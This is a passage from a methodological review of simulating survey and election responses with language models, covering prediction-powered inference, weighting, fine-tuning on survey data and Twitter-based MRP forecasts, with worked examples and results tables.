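Two differences between the studies probably explain much of the disagreement. First, Taday Morocho and colleagues' personas left out party and ideology, the only traits for which Chapala and colleagues found that the simulated groups clearly resembled their human counterparts. Second, the studies used different measures of accuracy. A model that gives everyone the most common answer can match many individuals but gets the overall distribution badly wrong. Adding almost any variety of profiles may spread out the answers and so improve the distribution, even if the model assigns those answers to the wrong people.

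### Personas that a model writes

One easy way to fill in traits missing from the census is to have a language model invent them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested this by leaving progressively more of each persona to the model. They drew 1,000 people per US state from census data on age, sex, race and state. In one version, a model added income, education and occupation. In another, it also added political affiliation and leisure interests. In the freest version, it wrote a whole description from the census traits alone. They generated about a million personas with six open models.

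The more a model wrote about the personas, the further left the simulated votes moved. When Llama 3.1 70B was both writer and voter, the personas with only census traits came closest to the 2024 presidential result, while the Democrats won every state with the free descriptions. The votes also moved left for 2016 and 2020, although those results were probably in the training data, and when one model wrote the personas and another voted. Personas with longer descriptions were also more likely to choose environmentally friendly cars and to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers*, but Li and colleagues had no human answers to compare these with.

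A demographic audit would not detect any of this drift, because all the versions start from the same census mix and so are equally far from the population when the cells contain only age, sex, race and state. An audit of the invented traits might detect some of it, for instance by comparing the personas' party affiliations with those in a good survey. That would be harder for free descriptions, whose tone also became more positive and more subjective as the model wrote more.

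### Which traits to weight by

These results fit what survey researchers have found with human samples. Weighting by region, sex and age group barely helped in Jang and colleagues' 2014 simulation of South Korean election polls. Song and Hong report that Jang and colleagues found the benefit depended on how well the weighting traits explained the vote.

Suppose a panel is 60% liberal and 40% conservative in every age group, while the population is evenly split. If 80% of liberals and 20% of conservatives support a policy, the panel puts support at 56% instead of 50%. Weighting by age leaves the estimate at 56%, even if the ages match the census exactly. Weighting by ideology brings it to 50%, provided the answers within each ideological group are right.

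Weighting by traits that a sample gets badly wrong can noticeably change the results. 허, 윤 and 이 (2004), in *Sample Distortion in Social Surveys and Effects of Weighting Adjustment*, examined 18 Korean surveys of people and found too many highly educated respondents and too few manual workers. Raking that included education and occupation changed the results considerably but reduced the effective sample size. Such a change doesn't necessarily make results more accurate. Researchers can get totals for education and occupation from official statistics, but party and ideology, which matter most in simulations of American opinion, are not in the census. Weighting by those requires totals from a survey of people.

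## Experiments that correct simulated answers with a human sample

A survey of people can do more than supply totals for weighting. If a researcher puts one question to a random sample of people and has the model predict the same people's answers, the gap between the two measures the model's error on that question, and the researcher can subtract it. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference (PPI). For an average, the formula is

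estimate = average prediction over a large file + average of (real answer − prediction) in the human sample.

Suppose a researcher has a census file that lists people's traits but not their opinions. A language model predicts an answer for everyone in the file, and 62% of the predictions are yes. The researcher then interviews 500 people chosen at random. The model predicts 61% yes for these 500, but only 53% of them say yes. The model's predictions are therefore about 8 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54%.

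The census file already has the right mix of people, so there is no composition error to remove. The correction addresses the average within-group error that weighting does not remove. It works even for errors that all groups share, such as a tilt towards socially acceptable answers.

Rearranging the example as 53 + (62 − 61) = 54 shows the model's contribution more clearly. The interviews alone give 53%. The model's average prediction is one point lower for the sample than for the census file, which suggests that the sample happens to contain slightly too many people inclined to say no, so the formula adds a point. If the model's predictions were another 20 points too high for everyone, both averages would rise by 20 and the estimate would still be 54%. A model whose overall level is badly wrong can therefore still be useful here, as long as its predictions are higher for people who say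 yes than for people who say no.

### Origins in survey sampling

Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the formula is identical to one Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. Survey statisticians usually got their predictions from a regression on census traits, whereas PPI accepts predictions from any source, including a language model. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes the same equivalence and adds that most newer research goes beyond averages to quantities such as regression coefficients.

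Later researchers added a factor, λ, that controls how much the predictions count:

estimate = sample average + λ × (average prediction in the file − average prediction in the sample).

This version is called PPI++, and Mozer shows that it too has an older counterpart, the generalised regression estimator. It is ordinary PPI when λ = 1 and ignores the model when λ = 0. In the example, λ = 0.5 would give 53.5%. With a very large file, the λ that gives the most precise estimate is the covariance of answers and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions. The researcher estimates this ratio from the human sample.

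Tuning matters because the untuned correction can be worse than using no model. Its precision depends on the variance of (real answer − prediction), which equals the variance of the real answers, plus the variance of the predictions, minus twice their covariance. If the best λ is below one half, this sum exceeds the variance of the real answers alone, so the untuned correction adds more noise than it removes. A similar problem may explain why Kim and Cho's corrected Korean panel was less accurate than the same respondents' answers used directly.

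### How much precision the model adds

With well-scaled predictions and a very large file, the gain follows a simple rule:

effective sample size = n / (1 − R²).

Here n is the number of interviews, and R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions explain. If R² is 0.10, 500 interviews give the precision of about 556, which cuts the margin of error in the example from 4.4 points to 4.1. An R² of 0.40 would give the precision of 833. The digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study had a typical correlation of 0.2 with their human counterparts, so R² would be 0.04 and 500 interviews would give the precision of 521.

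Adding more synthetic respondents barely improves precision. With an R² of 0.10 and 10,000 synthetic respondents, the 500 interviews give the same precision as 552 interviews alone. An unlimited number of synthetic respondents would raise that only to 556.

In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu measured the gain for 83 survey questions. They took 37 questions on political attitudes, social attitudes and well-being from the 2022 General Social Survey, and 46 from the 2017 National Health Interview Survey. The large file was the American Community Survey, with more than three million records for each year. Neither human survey is a simple random sample, so Wei and Zhu used weighted averages in both parts of the formula.

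They compared three kinds of predictor, all limited to traits that the census file also records, such as age, race, education, occupation and income. The first, the historical predictor, was a conventional machine-learning model trained on answers to the same questions in earlier years. The second used only the current survey, splitting respondents into several groups and predicting each group's answers with a model trained on the other groups. The third was a language model given each person's profile and the question. The table shows the average gain in effective sample size when estimating a population average.

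| Predictor | Health questions | General Social Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on earlier years | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Trained on the current survey | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

For a question that all 3,544 General Social Survey respondents answered, the historical predictor would be worth about 270 extra interviews and the language model about 100. The language model's figure is somewhat high because Wei and Zhu tried several models and the table shows the one with the largest gain on each survey.

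Gains varied widely between questions. The historical predictor's gain reached 34 to 36% for self-rated health, physical limitations and vigorous exercise, and 21 to 23% for home ownership, social class, computer use and legalising marijuana. Gains were small for many other social and political attitudes, which is unsurprising because the census file doesn't include party or ideology. When Wei and Zhu estimated how answers vary with sex, age, education or race, rather than the average answer, both the historical predictor and the best language model gave gains of only 1 to 3% on the General Social Survey.

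Language models have the advantage of needing no earlier answers to the question. For self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.44 with people's answers. A conventional predictor reached 0.33 after training on 100 people and 0.46 after training on 1,000. A language model could therefore help most with a new question in a small survey. But self-rated health is one of the most predictable of the 83 outcomes, so a new political question would probably benefit less.

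### Corrections from 100 people

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried the correction with just 100 human respondents. They used two surveys. The first was a US health survey in which people listed what they had eaten in the past 24 hours, and the target was their average energy intake. The second was Pew's American Trends Panel, from which they took two questions, one on how people's standard of living compares with their parents' at the same age, and one on how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of their decisions.

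The researchers generated answers with GPT-4o mini and three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In some runs, they prompted the models with demographic traits or with a persona written from the person's earlier answers. In others, they fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on earlier waves of the same survey or on SubPOP, a large collection of other survey results. The table averages the results over the three questions. Error is the gap between the estimate and the full survey's average, as a percentage of that average.

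| Source of the answers | Error, uncorrected | Error, untuned correction | Error, tuned correction | Gain in effective sample size, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic traits | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Persona from earlier answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier waves | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on SubPOP | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

Krsteski and colleagues summarise the tuned result as bias below 5%, which is true of every method except the personas. However, this low bias is mostly due to the 100 people. The tuning set λ at about 0.15 for the diet question, 0.3 for the one on living standards and 0.05 for the one on the Supreme Court, so the estimates depended mostly on the human answers. As the last column shows, the models added little. On average, adding their answers to 100 interviews was equivalent to having 101 to 107 interviews,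 and the best single result, from personas on the diet question, was equivalent to having 114.

The remaining error is probably mostly due to chance, because the correction is close to unbiased in theory and a sample of 100 is small. If answers to the living-standards question have a standard deviation of 1.2 on its six-point scale, the average of 100 people's answers alone would typically be off by about 4%. All three values of λ are below one half, which also explains why the untuned correction did so much worse, reducing the effective sample size by 32 to 43% on average.

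A researcher could instead use some of the human answers for fine-tuning. Those answers can't simply be reused for the correction, because a model fits its training answers unusually well, which would make the correction too small. Krsteski and colleagues tried five splits of 1,000 answers from the diet survey, using between 10 and 80% for fine-tuning. The error was lowest with 200 answers for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction. Larger fine-tuning shares tended to increase the gain in effective sample size, but also the error and uncertainty of the results.

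They didn't test a split with no fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't establish that using even 200 answers for fine-tuning helped. By the precision rule, the remaining 800 interviews, combined with the model's predictions, give a more precise estimate than the original 1,000 alone only if the fine-tuned model's R² is above 0.20. The best gain in the table's experiments, 14%, corresponds to an R² of about 0.12. Researchers can also avoid dividing the answers between fine-tuning and correction by rotating them, as Wei and Zhu did with their second predictor. Each answer then helps train the model and also helps correct predictions from a version that never saw it. This requires training the model several times, which takes a lot of computation for a language model.

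### Why a correct total can make groups worse

Subtracting the average error from every prediction can make the predictions for some groups less accurate. Suppose a model's estimate is 10 points too high for group A and 2 points too low for group B, and the groups are equally large. The model's national estimate is then 4 points too high. Subtracting 4 from every prediction corrects the national estimate, but leaves A's estimate 6 points too high and B's 6 points too low, three times B's original error. The estimated difference between A and B is still wrong by 12 points.

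More interviews would not help, because they would only measure the 4 points more precisely. Mozer proves this for the difference between the two arms of an experiment, and the same algebra applies to demographic groups.

Krsteski and colleagues checked seven groups in the diet survey after applying a single pooled correction to a fine-tuned model. The error for women rose from 4.6 to 7.3%. Tigre and Souto cite this as a warning and report it as a 58.5% increase in bias, but the increase is only 2.7 percentage points on a small initial error. The error for men fell from 13.9 to 8.7%, which was still larger than the error for women. The errors for the other five groups, defined by race or household income, all fell by 2 to 4 points. A pooled correction can therefore make the error worse for one group, but in this test it reduced the error for the other six.

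Mozer's remedy is to calculate a separate correction for each group. In the example, that means subtracting 10 points from A and adding 2 to B, which also corrects the difference between them. However, each correction then depends only on the interviews in that group. If 100 interviews are spread evenly over ten groups, each group has ten people, and a yes-or-no estimate for it has a margin of error of about 30 points. This is the same problem of thin cells that led pollsters to MRP. Mozer also recommends interviewing more people in the groups where the model's errors vary most, which is an old rule from survey design.

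Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, show that directly reusing corrections from other questions, which could save interviews, gives biased results whenever the model's errors differ between questions. As machine bias showed, errors on survey questions differ a great deal. A safer approach is to learn from the other questions how to adjust the model's predictions, then correct the adjusted predictions with human answers to the new question. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this improves on the tuned correction only if the relation between predictions and answers is curved, because tuning already makes the best use of a straight-line relation.

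### When the human sample is skewed too

All of this assumes that the people interviewed are a random sample of the target population, or that survey weights make them equivalent to one. Real samples suffer from nonresponse, and PPI does not remove the bias this causes. For the simple formula with λ = 1, the remaining error is

share who don't respond × (model's average error for nonrespondents − model's average error for respondents).

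This is the coverage-error formula with the model's errors in place of people's answers. In the first example, the model overestimated support by 8 points among the people who answered. Suppose half of those invited refused, and the model overestimates support among them by 14 points. The model's average error is then 11 points, and true support is 62 − 11 = 51%, so the corrected estimate of 54% is 3 points too high. If 97% refused, as in the Pew survey described earlier, the corrected estimate would be almost 6 points too high.

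The formula also shows when predictions help with nonresponse. If older people refuse more often and the model correctly predicts how their answers differ from younger people's, its errors will be similar for respondents and nonrespondents, and the bias will be small. If people refuse for reasons that their traits don't reveal, such as distrust of pollsters, the model probably can't predict how their answers differ.

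Tigre and Souto tested an estimator that also models who responds. It needs more data than PPI. The researcher must have a complete list of everyone invited, a record of who responded, the traits and a language model's prediction for everybody on the list, and the respondents' answers. The estimate is the average, over everyone invited, of

m + (R / p) × (Y − m).

Here Y is the person's answer, R is 1 if the person responded and 0 if not, p is the estimated probability that someone like them responds, and m is the answer expected from someone like them. A statistical model estimates m from the respondents' answers, using the language model's prediction as one more trait. For people who didn't respond, the second term is zero and the formula uses only m. If someone with a 25% chance of responding does respond, the gap between their answer and m counts four times, once for them and three times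 for similar people who didn't respond. If everyone were equally likely to respond and m were the language model's prediction, this would be the PPI formula.

Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust because it needs only one of its two models to be right. Among people with the same traits, the expected error is

(1 − true p / estimated p) × (m − true average answer).

The product is zero if either factor is zero, and the error can still be small if both models are somewhat wrong. For instance, if the true p is 80% of the estimated p and m is 5 points too high, the error is 0.2 × 5 = 1 point.

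This protection depends on the same assumption as ordinary weighting, that respondents resemble nonrespondents with the same traits. Tigre and Souto tested the estimator when this assumption held and when it failed, using two datasets that pair people's answers with a language model's. One contains 2,286 respondents to the 2016 American National Election Studies, who rated their feelings towards the two main parties from 0 to 100. The other contains 2,058 people who said whether they would buy certain groceries at given prices. The researchers imitated nonresponse by hiding some of the human answers, so they still knew the true average. In some trials the chance that an answer was hidden depended on the person's known traits, and in others on the answer itself. They repeated each test 1,000 times. In the table, coverage is how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true average.

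| Outcome | Error, response depends on traits | Coverage | Error, response depends on the answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings towards Democratic Party | at most 0.02 points | 95–96% | 5.3 points | 0% |
| Feelings towards Republican Party | at most 0.03 points | 96% | 5.7 points | 0.4% |
| Share who would buy | at most 0.04 points | 95–97% | 1.8 points | 4.2% |

The uncorrected synthetic averages for the two parties were off by about 12 and 14 points, so the estimator reduced the error by more than half even where it failed. But its confidence intervals almost never contained the true values, and a researcher could not detect this from the data without the hidden answers. Political polls may often have this problem, since people's views can affect their willingness to talk to a pollster.

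In separate tests on artificial data, the average error was close to zero whenever at least one of the two models was right and response depended only on traits, but the confidence intervals were less reliable. When only the model of the answers was right, nominal 95% intervals contained the truth in 88 to 94% of trials. In a test where the language model's answers were wrong and some people were more likely to respond than others, PPI removed only about 40% of the error and PPI++ about 60%, while the doubly robust estimator removed nearly all of it.

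The researchers chose the rules for both the artificial and the hidden nonresponse, so neither test shows how well the estimator works with real refusals. Few surveys could supply the data it needs, which include a full list of invitations. A company that emails a questionnaire to its customers has such a list, but a pollster who recruits through online advertisements doesn't. Tigre and Souto don't promise that adding a language model improves precision, and they give no minimum number of respondents.

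They also retract a correction formula from an earlier version of their work. Its estimate of the model's error cancelled out of the algebra, so it had no effect on the result. The formula had seemed to work because the final estimate relied on the human answers. Krsteski and colleagues' results could be misread in a similar but milder way. In both cases, reporting the estimate from the human sample alone would help prevent the misreading.

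### Training a model on survey results

PPI and the doubly robust estimator both require people to answer the new question. Fine-tuning on old surveys could provide estimates before anyone has been asked. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduced the SubPOP dataset for this purpose. Its training set has 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the answers of 22 groups defined by traits such as region, education and party. The model was trained to predict how each group's answers to each question were distributed across the options. The surveys are weighted to the US population, so the model learns from a more representative mix of people than the web provides.

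They tested four open base models on about 500 Pew questions from other waves and 133 questions from the General Social Survey. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between people's answers and those of the largest model, Llama 3 70B. The last row is the distance between the full sample and a random redraw of its respondents, which indicates how close a perfect model could come.

| | Other Pew questions | General Social Survey |
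|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt, no fine-tuning | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Redrawn sample of people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32% on the Pew questions and 40% on the General Social Survey, but the remaining distance was still about three times that of the redrawn sample. Fine-tuning also helped with groups that were not in the training data. For Llama 2 7B, it closed about 45% of the gap between prompting and the redrawn sample for age groups, which the training data did not include, compared with 47% for the 22 groups it did include.

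The fine-tuned model also reproduced differences between groups better. In the human data, people with similar education answer more alike than people with very different education. The fine-tuned Llama 2 showed a similar pattern, unlike the original model. This is more promising than the CultureLLM results, perhaps because CultureLLM was trained on national averages, while SubPOP uses the answers of groups within one country. But Suh and colleagues tested groups defined by a single trait, such as college graduates. They leave open whether the method works for combinations of traits, which weighting by cells requires.

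More training data would improve the models only slowly. A quarter of the data gave 72 to 78% of the improvement from the full set. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that one of their smaller models would need 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions, to reach a distance of 0.07.

Krsteski and colleagues' experiment provides a useful outside check on models fine-tuned on SubPOP. Without correction, their fine-tuned models had an error of 181% on the diet question, compared with 88% for the same models prompted with demographic traits. This failure isn't surprising, because estimating what someone ate is very different from answering multiple-choice opinion questions. But the fine-tuned models also did no better overall on the two Pew questions, with errors of 45 and 33%, compared with 48 and 31% for prompting. Two questions are too few to overturn a test on more than 600, but they show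 that a good average across many questions is a poor guide to how a model will do on the next one. Suh and colleagues present their model as an aid for pilot tests and survey design, not a replacement for respondents.

### A European model that starts from the national figure

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) reports a larger project of the same kind. Imam fine-tuned an open-weight model on more than 12 million published results from about 40 European countries. Each result gives one group's answers to one question. Imam founded Bineric AI, which sells a simulation platform based on the model. The paper includes several unfavourable results, but Imam does not disclose the sources, the training details or the fine-tuned model, so nobody else can reproduce the results.

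The model usually starts from the national result for a question and predicts how far each group departs from it, so it can't replace the survey that produces that result. Imam compared the model with using the national result for every group, and measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers placed on the wrong options.

| Source of the questions | National figure | Imam's model |
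|---|---|---|
| 278 new questions, nearly all from survey series used in training | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Social attitudes survey | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| Transit operator's passenger survey | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Migration attitudes study | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Travel surveys | 10.1% | 10.8% |

On the 278 questions, a simple statistical model that adds each group's typical departure on earlier questions had an error of 5.1%. Imam's headline improvement of 12% over that model is 0.6 percentage points. The other four rows come from outside the main training sources. The model's adjustments made the estimates slightly worse on all four, though the difference for the travel surveys could be due to chance. Imam proposes a rule for when to fall back on the national figure. Setting the rule's threshold requires human results for some of the survey's questions, and Imam has tested the rule only on an earlier version of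 the model.

General-purpose models did better than Imam's model on new questions. Given the same information for 1,000 group results, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 had errors of 3.7% and 3.3%, compared with 4.7% for Imam's model. In another test, on recent results mostly from repeated questions, the two Claude models had errors of 3.7% to 3.9%, compared with 5.1% when the national figure was used for every group.

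The models here were given the survey average and had only to adjust it, which may explain why they appear to do clearly better than models in the studies where models did worse than the average. Their training data may also have included earlier results for the repeated questions. Without a starting figure, Imam's own model can go far wrong. It predicted that 45% of passengers would change their behaviour in response to a planned metro closure, but when Imam supplied a standard transport estimate of 9.3%, it predicted 11.8%. The closure has not happened yet, so neither prediction can be checked against a real outcome.

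## Tests against election results and new polls

An election is a stricter test of a simulated survey than most, because the forecaster makes the estimate before there is a result that a model could have been trained on. Researchers have tried two methods. In one, a language model processes what real people post online and classifies each author's traits and likely vote. In the other, called silicon sampling, the model generates the votes itself. Unlike simulated voters, posts written during a campaign provide new data about what people think, though only about people who post.

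### Classifying people by their posts

In *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* (2026), Cerina and Duch estimated the 2020 US presidential vote from Twitter. Between July and November 2020, they collected English-language tweets that mentioned Trump or Biden, searching around the centre of every congressional district to cover the whole country. This produced about 3 million tweets by 492,539 users. They randomly sampled 4,459 of the users with at least ten tweets and had GPT-3.5 label each user from their profile and ten tweets.

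One prompt asked the model for the user's location. Another asked for sex, age, ethnicity, income, education and the 2016 and 2020 votes, in random order. A fixed order could have biased the labels, since a model that has just written "highly educated" may be more likely to write "Democrat" next, whatever the tweets contain.

Nobody knows the users' true traits, so Cerina and Duch compared the labels with those of paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Where the workers and GPT-3.5 both chose one of the two main parties for 2020, they agreed 97% of the time. They agreed much less about who would vote. Workers labelled 354 users as non-voters, and GPT-3.5 gave only 71 of them the same label. GPT-3.5 also tended to assign users higher incomes than the workers did. Cerina and Duch estimate that in a sample of 1,000, replacing a human labeller with GPT-3.5 would put about 590 more people in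 the group with household incomes above $100,000. Weighting by income relies on these labels, so it can't correct the mix of incomes if the labels are wrong.

### The MRP model

Cerina and Duch turned the labels into state estimates with MRP. They fitted a separate model for each of five choices: Republican, Democrat, Libertarian, Green and staying home. Each model estimates a person's log-odds, which is the logarithm of the chance of making that choice divided by the chance of not making it:

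log-odds = baseline + state + day + age + sex + ethnicity + income + education + 2016 vote + Σ βx.

Each named term is a number for the group the person belongs to, such as women or residents of Ohio. The x's are 12 facts about states and dates, including the choice's share in 2012 and 2016, the percentage of white residents and the number of COVID-19 deaths. Each β is the weight of one of these facts.

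If the model estimated each group's term separately, the terms for groups with few users would be unreliable. The model therefore pulls the terms for sex, ethnicity, education and past vote towards a common average. It pulls the terms for age and income towards those of the next bracket, and the terms for states partly towards those of neighbouring states.

The log-odds give a probability for every cell, and census counts then weight the cells:

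probability = exp(log-odds) / (1 + exp(log-odds))

state estimate = Σ (probability × people in the cell) / Σ people in the cell, over the state's cells.

Suppose 30% of a state's people are in a cell with log-odds of 1 and the other 70% are in a cell with log-odds of −0.5. The probabilities are 73% and 38%, so the state estimate is 48%. The real table has 117,844 cells.

### Correcting for who posts

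MRP assumes that people who tweet about the candidates vote like people in the same cell who don't. Cerina and Duch expected this to fail, because political preference itself affects who uses a platform. They therefore added one more term when fitting the model and left it out when making the estimates:

offset = log [(n₁ / N₁) / (n₀ / N₀)].

Here n₁ and N₁ are the numbers of people in the sample and the population who make the choice, and n₀ and N₀ are the same counts for everyone else. If Democrats are 60% of the sample and 50% of the population, the offset is log 1.5. Leaving it out divides the odds in every cell by 1.5, so a cell with 75% support (odds of 3 to 1) drops to 67% (2 to 1). In simulated data with this kind of selection, the correction reduced the average bias from about 9 percentage points to 1.5.

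An election poll is meant to estimate N₁, but Cerina and Duch took it from FiveThirtyEight's national forecasts, which rely on polls of people. The tweets could therefore add information about how support differed between groups and states, but much less about the national level of support.

### When the census lacks the joint counts

MRP needs the number of people in every cell, and the US census doesn't record how people voted. Cerina and Duch estimated the missing counts by combining census counts with other figures, but some of the results are implausible. Among Black men in Alabama aged 55 to 64 with no degree and a household income of $50,000 to $75,000, their table has 198 who voted Republican in 2016 and 110 who voted Democratic. That is the ratio for Alabama as a whole, although Black voters there are overwhelmingly Democratic. Past vote is evidently unrelated to race in the table's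 figures for the state.

*Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) gives a way to measure how much such guesses matter. The researcher calculates the lowest and highest estimates that any joint counts consistent with the known totals could give, instead of choosing one set of counts. In the four-cell example from the explanation of weighting, half the population is under 50 and 30% have degrees. Suppose the researcher doesn't know the share who are under 50 and have degrees. If that share is a, the estimate is 48% + 0.2 × a. The share can be anything from 0 to 30%, so the estimate must lie between 48% and 54%. Raking gave 51% and the true counts gave 52%.

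The range is only six points wide because a degree raises support by nearly the same number of points in both age groups. If the increase were exactly the same, the joint counts would make no difference. Cerina and Duch's model has no interactions between past vote and other traits, so the odd cells probably did little harm to their estimate for Alabama, but an estimate for Black voters in the state could be badly wrong.

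Marbach tested the method on four Swiss referendums, using census counts for age, sex and education and each canton's party vote shares. In three of the four, even the least accurate estimates within the bounds had a smaller average squared error across the cantons than ordinary MRP, which weighted by the census traits alone. Knowing the parties' totals therefore mattered more than knowing exactly how party related to the other traits. The bounds became much wider when Marbach let the effect of party differ by age, sex and education.

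Researchers who need a single number can take the relation between traits from a national survey and rake it to local totals, but this assumes that the relation is the same everywhere. The bounds avoid that assumption, but they are calculated as if the estimate for each cell were correct, so they would not reveal that a language model's answers were wrong.

### Accuracy in 2020 and 2024

The table shows errors in the estimated Republican lead over the Democrats across states in 2020. Typical error is the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error), which gives large misses extra weight.

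| Source | Typical error | Average tilt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 labels, ten tweets per user | 6 points | 5 towards Democrats |
| GPT-3.5 labels, five tweets per user | 10 points | 9 towards Democrats |
| Paid workers' labels, ten tweets per user | 11 points | 9 towards Democrats |
| ANES interviews, same MRP model | 3 points | none |
| FiveThirtyEight's forecast | 5 points | 4 towards Democrats |
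| 2016 results plus the national swing | 3 points | 1 towards Republicans |

The second row comes from 30,154 users, about seven times as many as the first, so a larger sample did not make up for having less text about each person.

Cerina and Duch describe their best estimate as on a par with FiveThirtyEight's, but the last row, which adds the same national swing to every state's 2016 result, is more accurate than both. It uses the true swing, which nobody knew before the election, but it shows how closely the 2020 state results followed those of 2016. The tweets' contribution is better judged by how well the estimates explain states' departures from the national swing. They explain 22% of that variation for Democrats and over 40% for Republicans, compared with about 60% for FiveThirtyEight.

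Some of that could also be recall, because Cerina and Duch used GPT-3.5 after the election, and its training text runs to September 2021. They consider it far-fetched that a model labelling users one at a time would adjust its labels to fit the known result, but data from 2020 can't rule this out.

The PoSSUM polls forecast the 2024 US presidential election before the result was known. *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* (Cerina and Duch, 2024) gave early estimates in October 2024, and *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) compared the final poll with the result. The polls used a version of GPT-4o that had finished training in October 2023, before Kamala Harris became a candidate.

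The sampling had also changed. Half of the search allowance went to trending topics, in order to reach people who rarely discuss politics. GPT-4o removed organisations, bots and people outside the United States. It then assigned each remaining user to a cell defined by sex, age, income, ethnicity and 2020 vote, and the program kept the user only if that cell's quota was not yet full. The final poll used 1,054 users. Its MRP model did not include the correction based on FiveThirtyEight's national figures, so the poll also tested its national-level estimates.

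The poll correctly predicted the winner in 49 states and the District of Columbia, missing only Nevada. A simpler method would have done as well. Shifting every state's 2020 margin by the poll's estimated national swing, 2.5 points toward the Republicans, would also have predicted 50 of the 51 winners, missing only Michigan.

PoSSUM's typical error on the margin was 7.3 points across all states but about 3 in the seven swing states. Errors were larger elsewhere mainly because MRP pulls unusual states towards the average, which rarely changes the predicted winner. In the states it shared with each pollster, PoSSUM's typical error was 1.1 points smaller than YouGov's and 2.2 points larger than AtlasIntel's. Its 90% intervals were much too narrow, containing only 61% of the results.

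PoSSUM underestimated the national swing, which was 5.9 points, and Hispanic voters may be one reason. Other polls showed them moving 18.9 points towards the Republicans since 2020, while PoSSUM found a shift of only 1.1 points. Cerina suspects that GPT-4o labelled many right-leaning Hispanic users as white. If so, the error came from sorting people into the wrong cells, and weighting the cells by census counts can't correct it.

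PoSSUM's pooled polls also overestimated support for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. by 3.6 points and Cornel West by 3 points. Cerina suggests several possible reasons, including that GPT-4o was repeating polls from 2023, when such candidates looked competitive. If so, a model that reads new posts can still rely on old information when the posts are unclear.

### Forecasts with simulated voters

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a test on 14 competitive races. Verasight sells surveys of people, so the result suits its business, but the researchers fixed their forecasts five weeks before the vote. They adjusted a table of 21 million cells to the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification, then drew 1,000 personas from it for each state. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol gave the probability of each persona's vote. The comparison uses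 preliminary returns.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages, same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average tilt towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Much of the difference comes from the tilt. The square of the typical error equals the square of the tilt plus the average squared error that remains without it. Removing the tilt would therefore leave typical errors of 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls, a gap that could easily be chance with only 14 races. But a forecaster can't remove a tilt without knowing it in advance.

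The personas had roughly the right mix of past votes and parties, so most of the error probably came from the answers GPT-6-sol gave for them, or from misjudging who would turn out. The simulated groups differed from one another in the same directions as the groups in the CNN Voter Poll (the correlation was 0.79), but by too little. The largest errors were among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 was also less accurate for independents in Argyle and colleagues' study.

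In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated voters more lifelike for the 2026 House elections. Cerina and Duch also worked on this project. The researchers gave the personas biographies and memories of major events, and gave some of them news as well. The model then answered in several stages based on how people answer survey questions, and the researchers used MRP to turn the answers into national and district estimates.

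The result was a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. For scale, the Democrats won the House vote by about 17 points in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. Personas with only demographic traits had given a less Democratic result, and Jonaitis and colleagues think the shift was in the correct direction. They acknowledge a persistent leftward bias and don't claim to have shown that the method is accurate.

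The two midterm simulations erred in opposite directions relative to the polls. Verasight's was about 2 points more Republican than the Senate polls, and Jonaitis and colleagues' was 10 points more Democratic than the House polls. The models, personas and races all differed, so this comparison can't show why. But a forecaster could not have fixed both simulations with a standard correction for left-wing bias.

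### Familiar questions and recall

Verasight's earlier tests compared simulated answers with new polls instead of election results. The first used 1,500 people, 1,500 synthetic respondents and six OpenAI models, according to Futurism. Verasight weighted both samples identically, so a different mix of people can't explain the gaps between their answers. Briefly's *Real polling asks real people, unlike synthetic sampling* quotes Verasight as saying that the models missed by 4 to 23 points on Trump's approval and on voting intentions for Congress. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump and almost never answered "don't know", while about 3% of people did.

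Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* added people's voting records and an answer about tariffs to the prompts, but still concluded that language models were not ready to replace surveys. In the later test with GPT-5.4 personas, Verasight tried to build the strongest version of the method it could. The personas did far better on Trump's approval than on the strike in Venezuela. Morris and colleagues concluded that the method can recover overall opinion on a few prominent partisan questions but fails on almost everything else.

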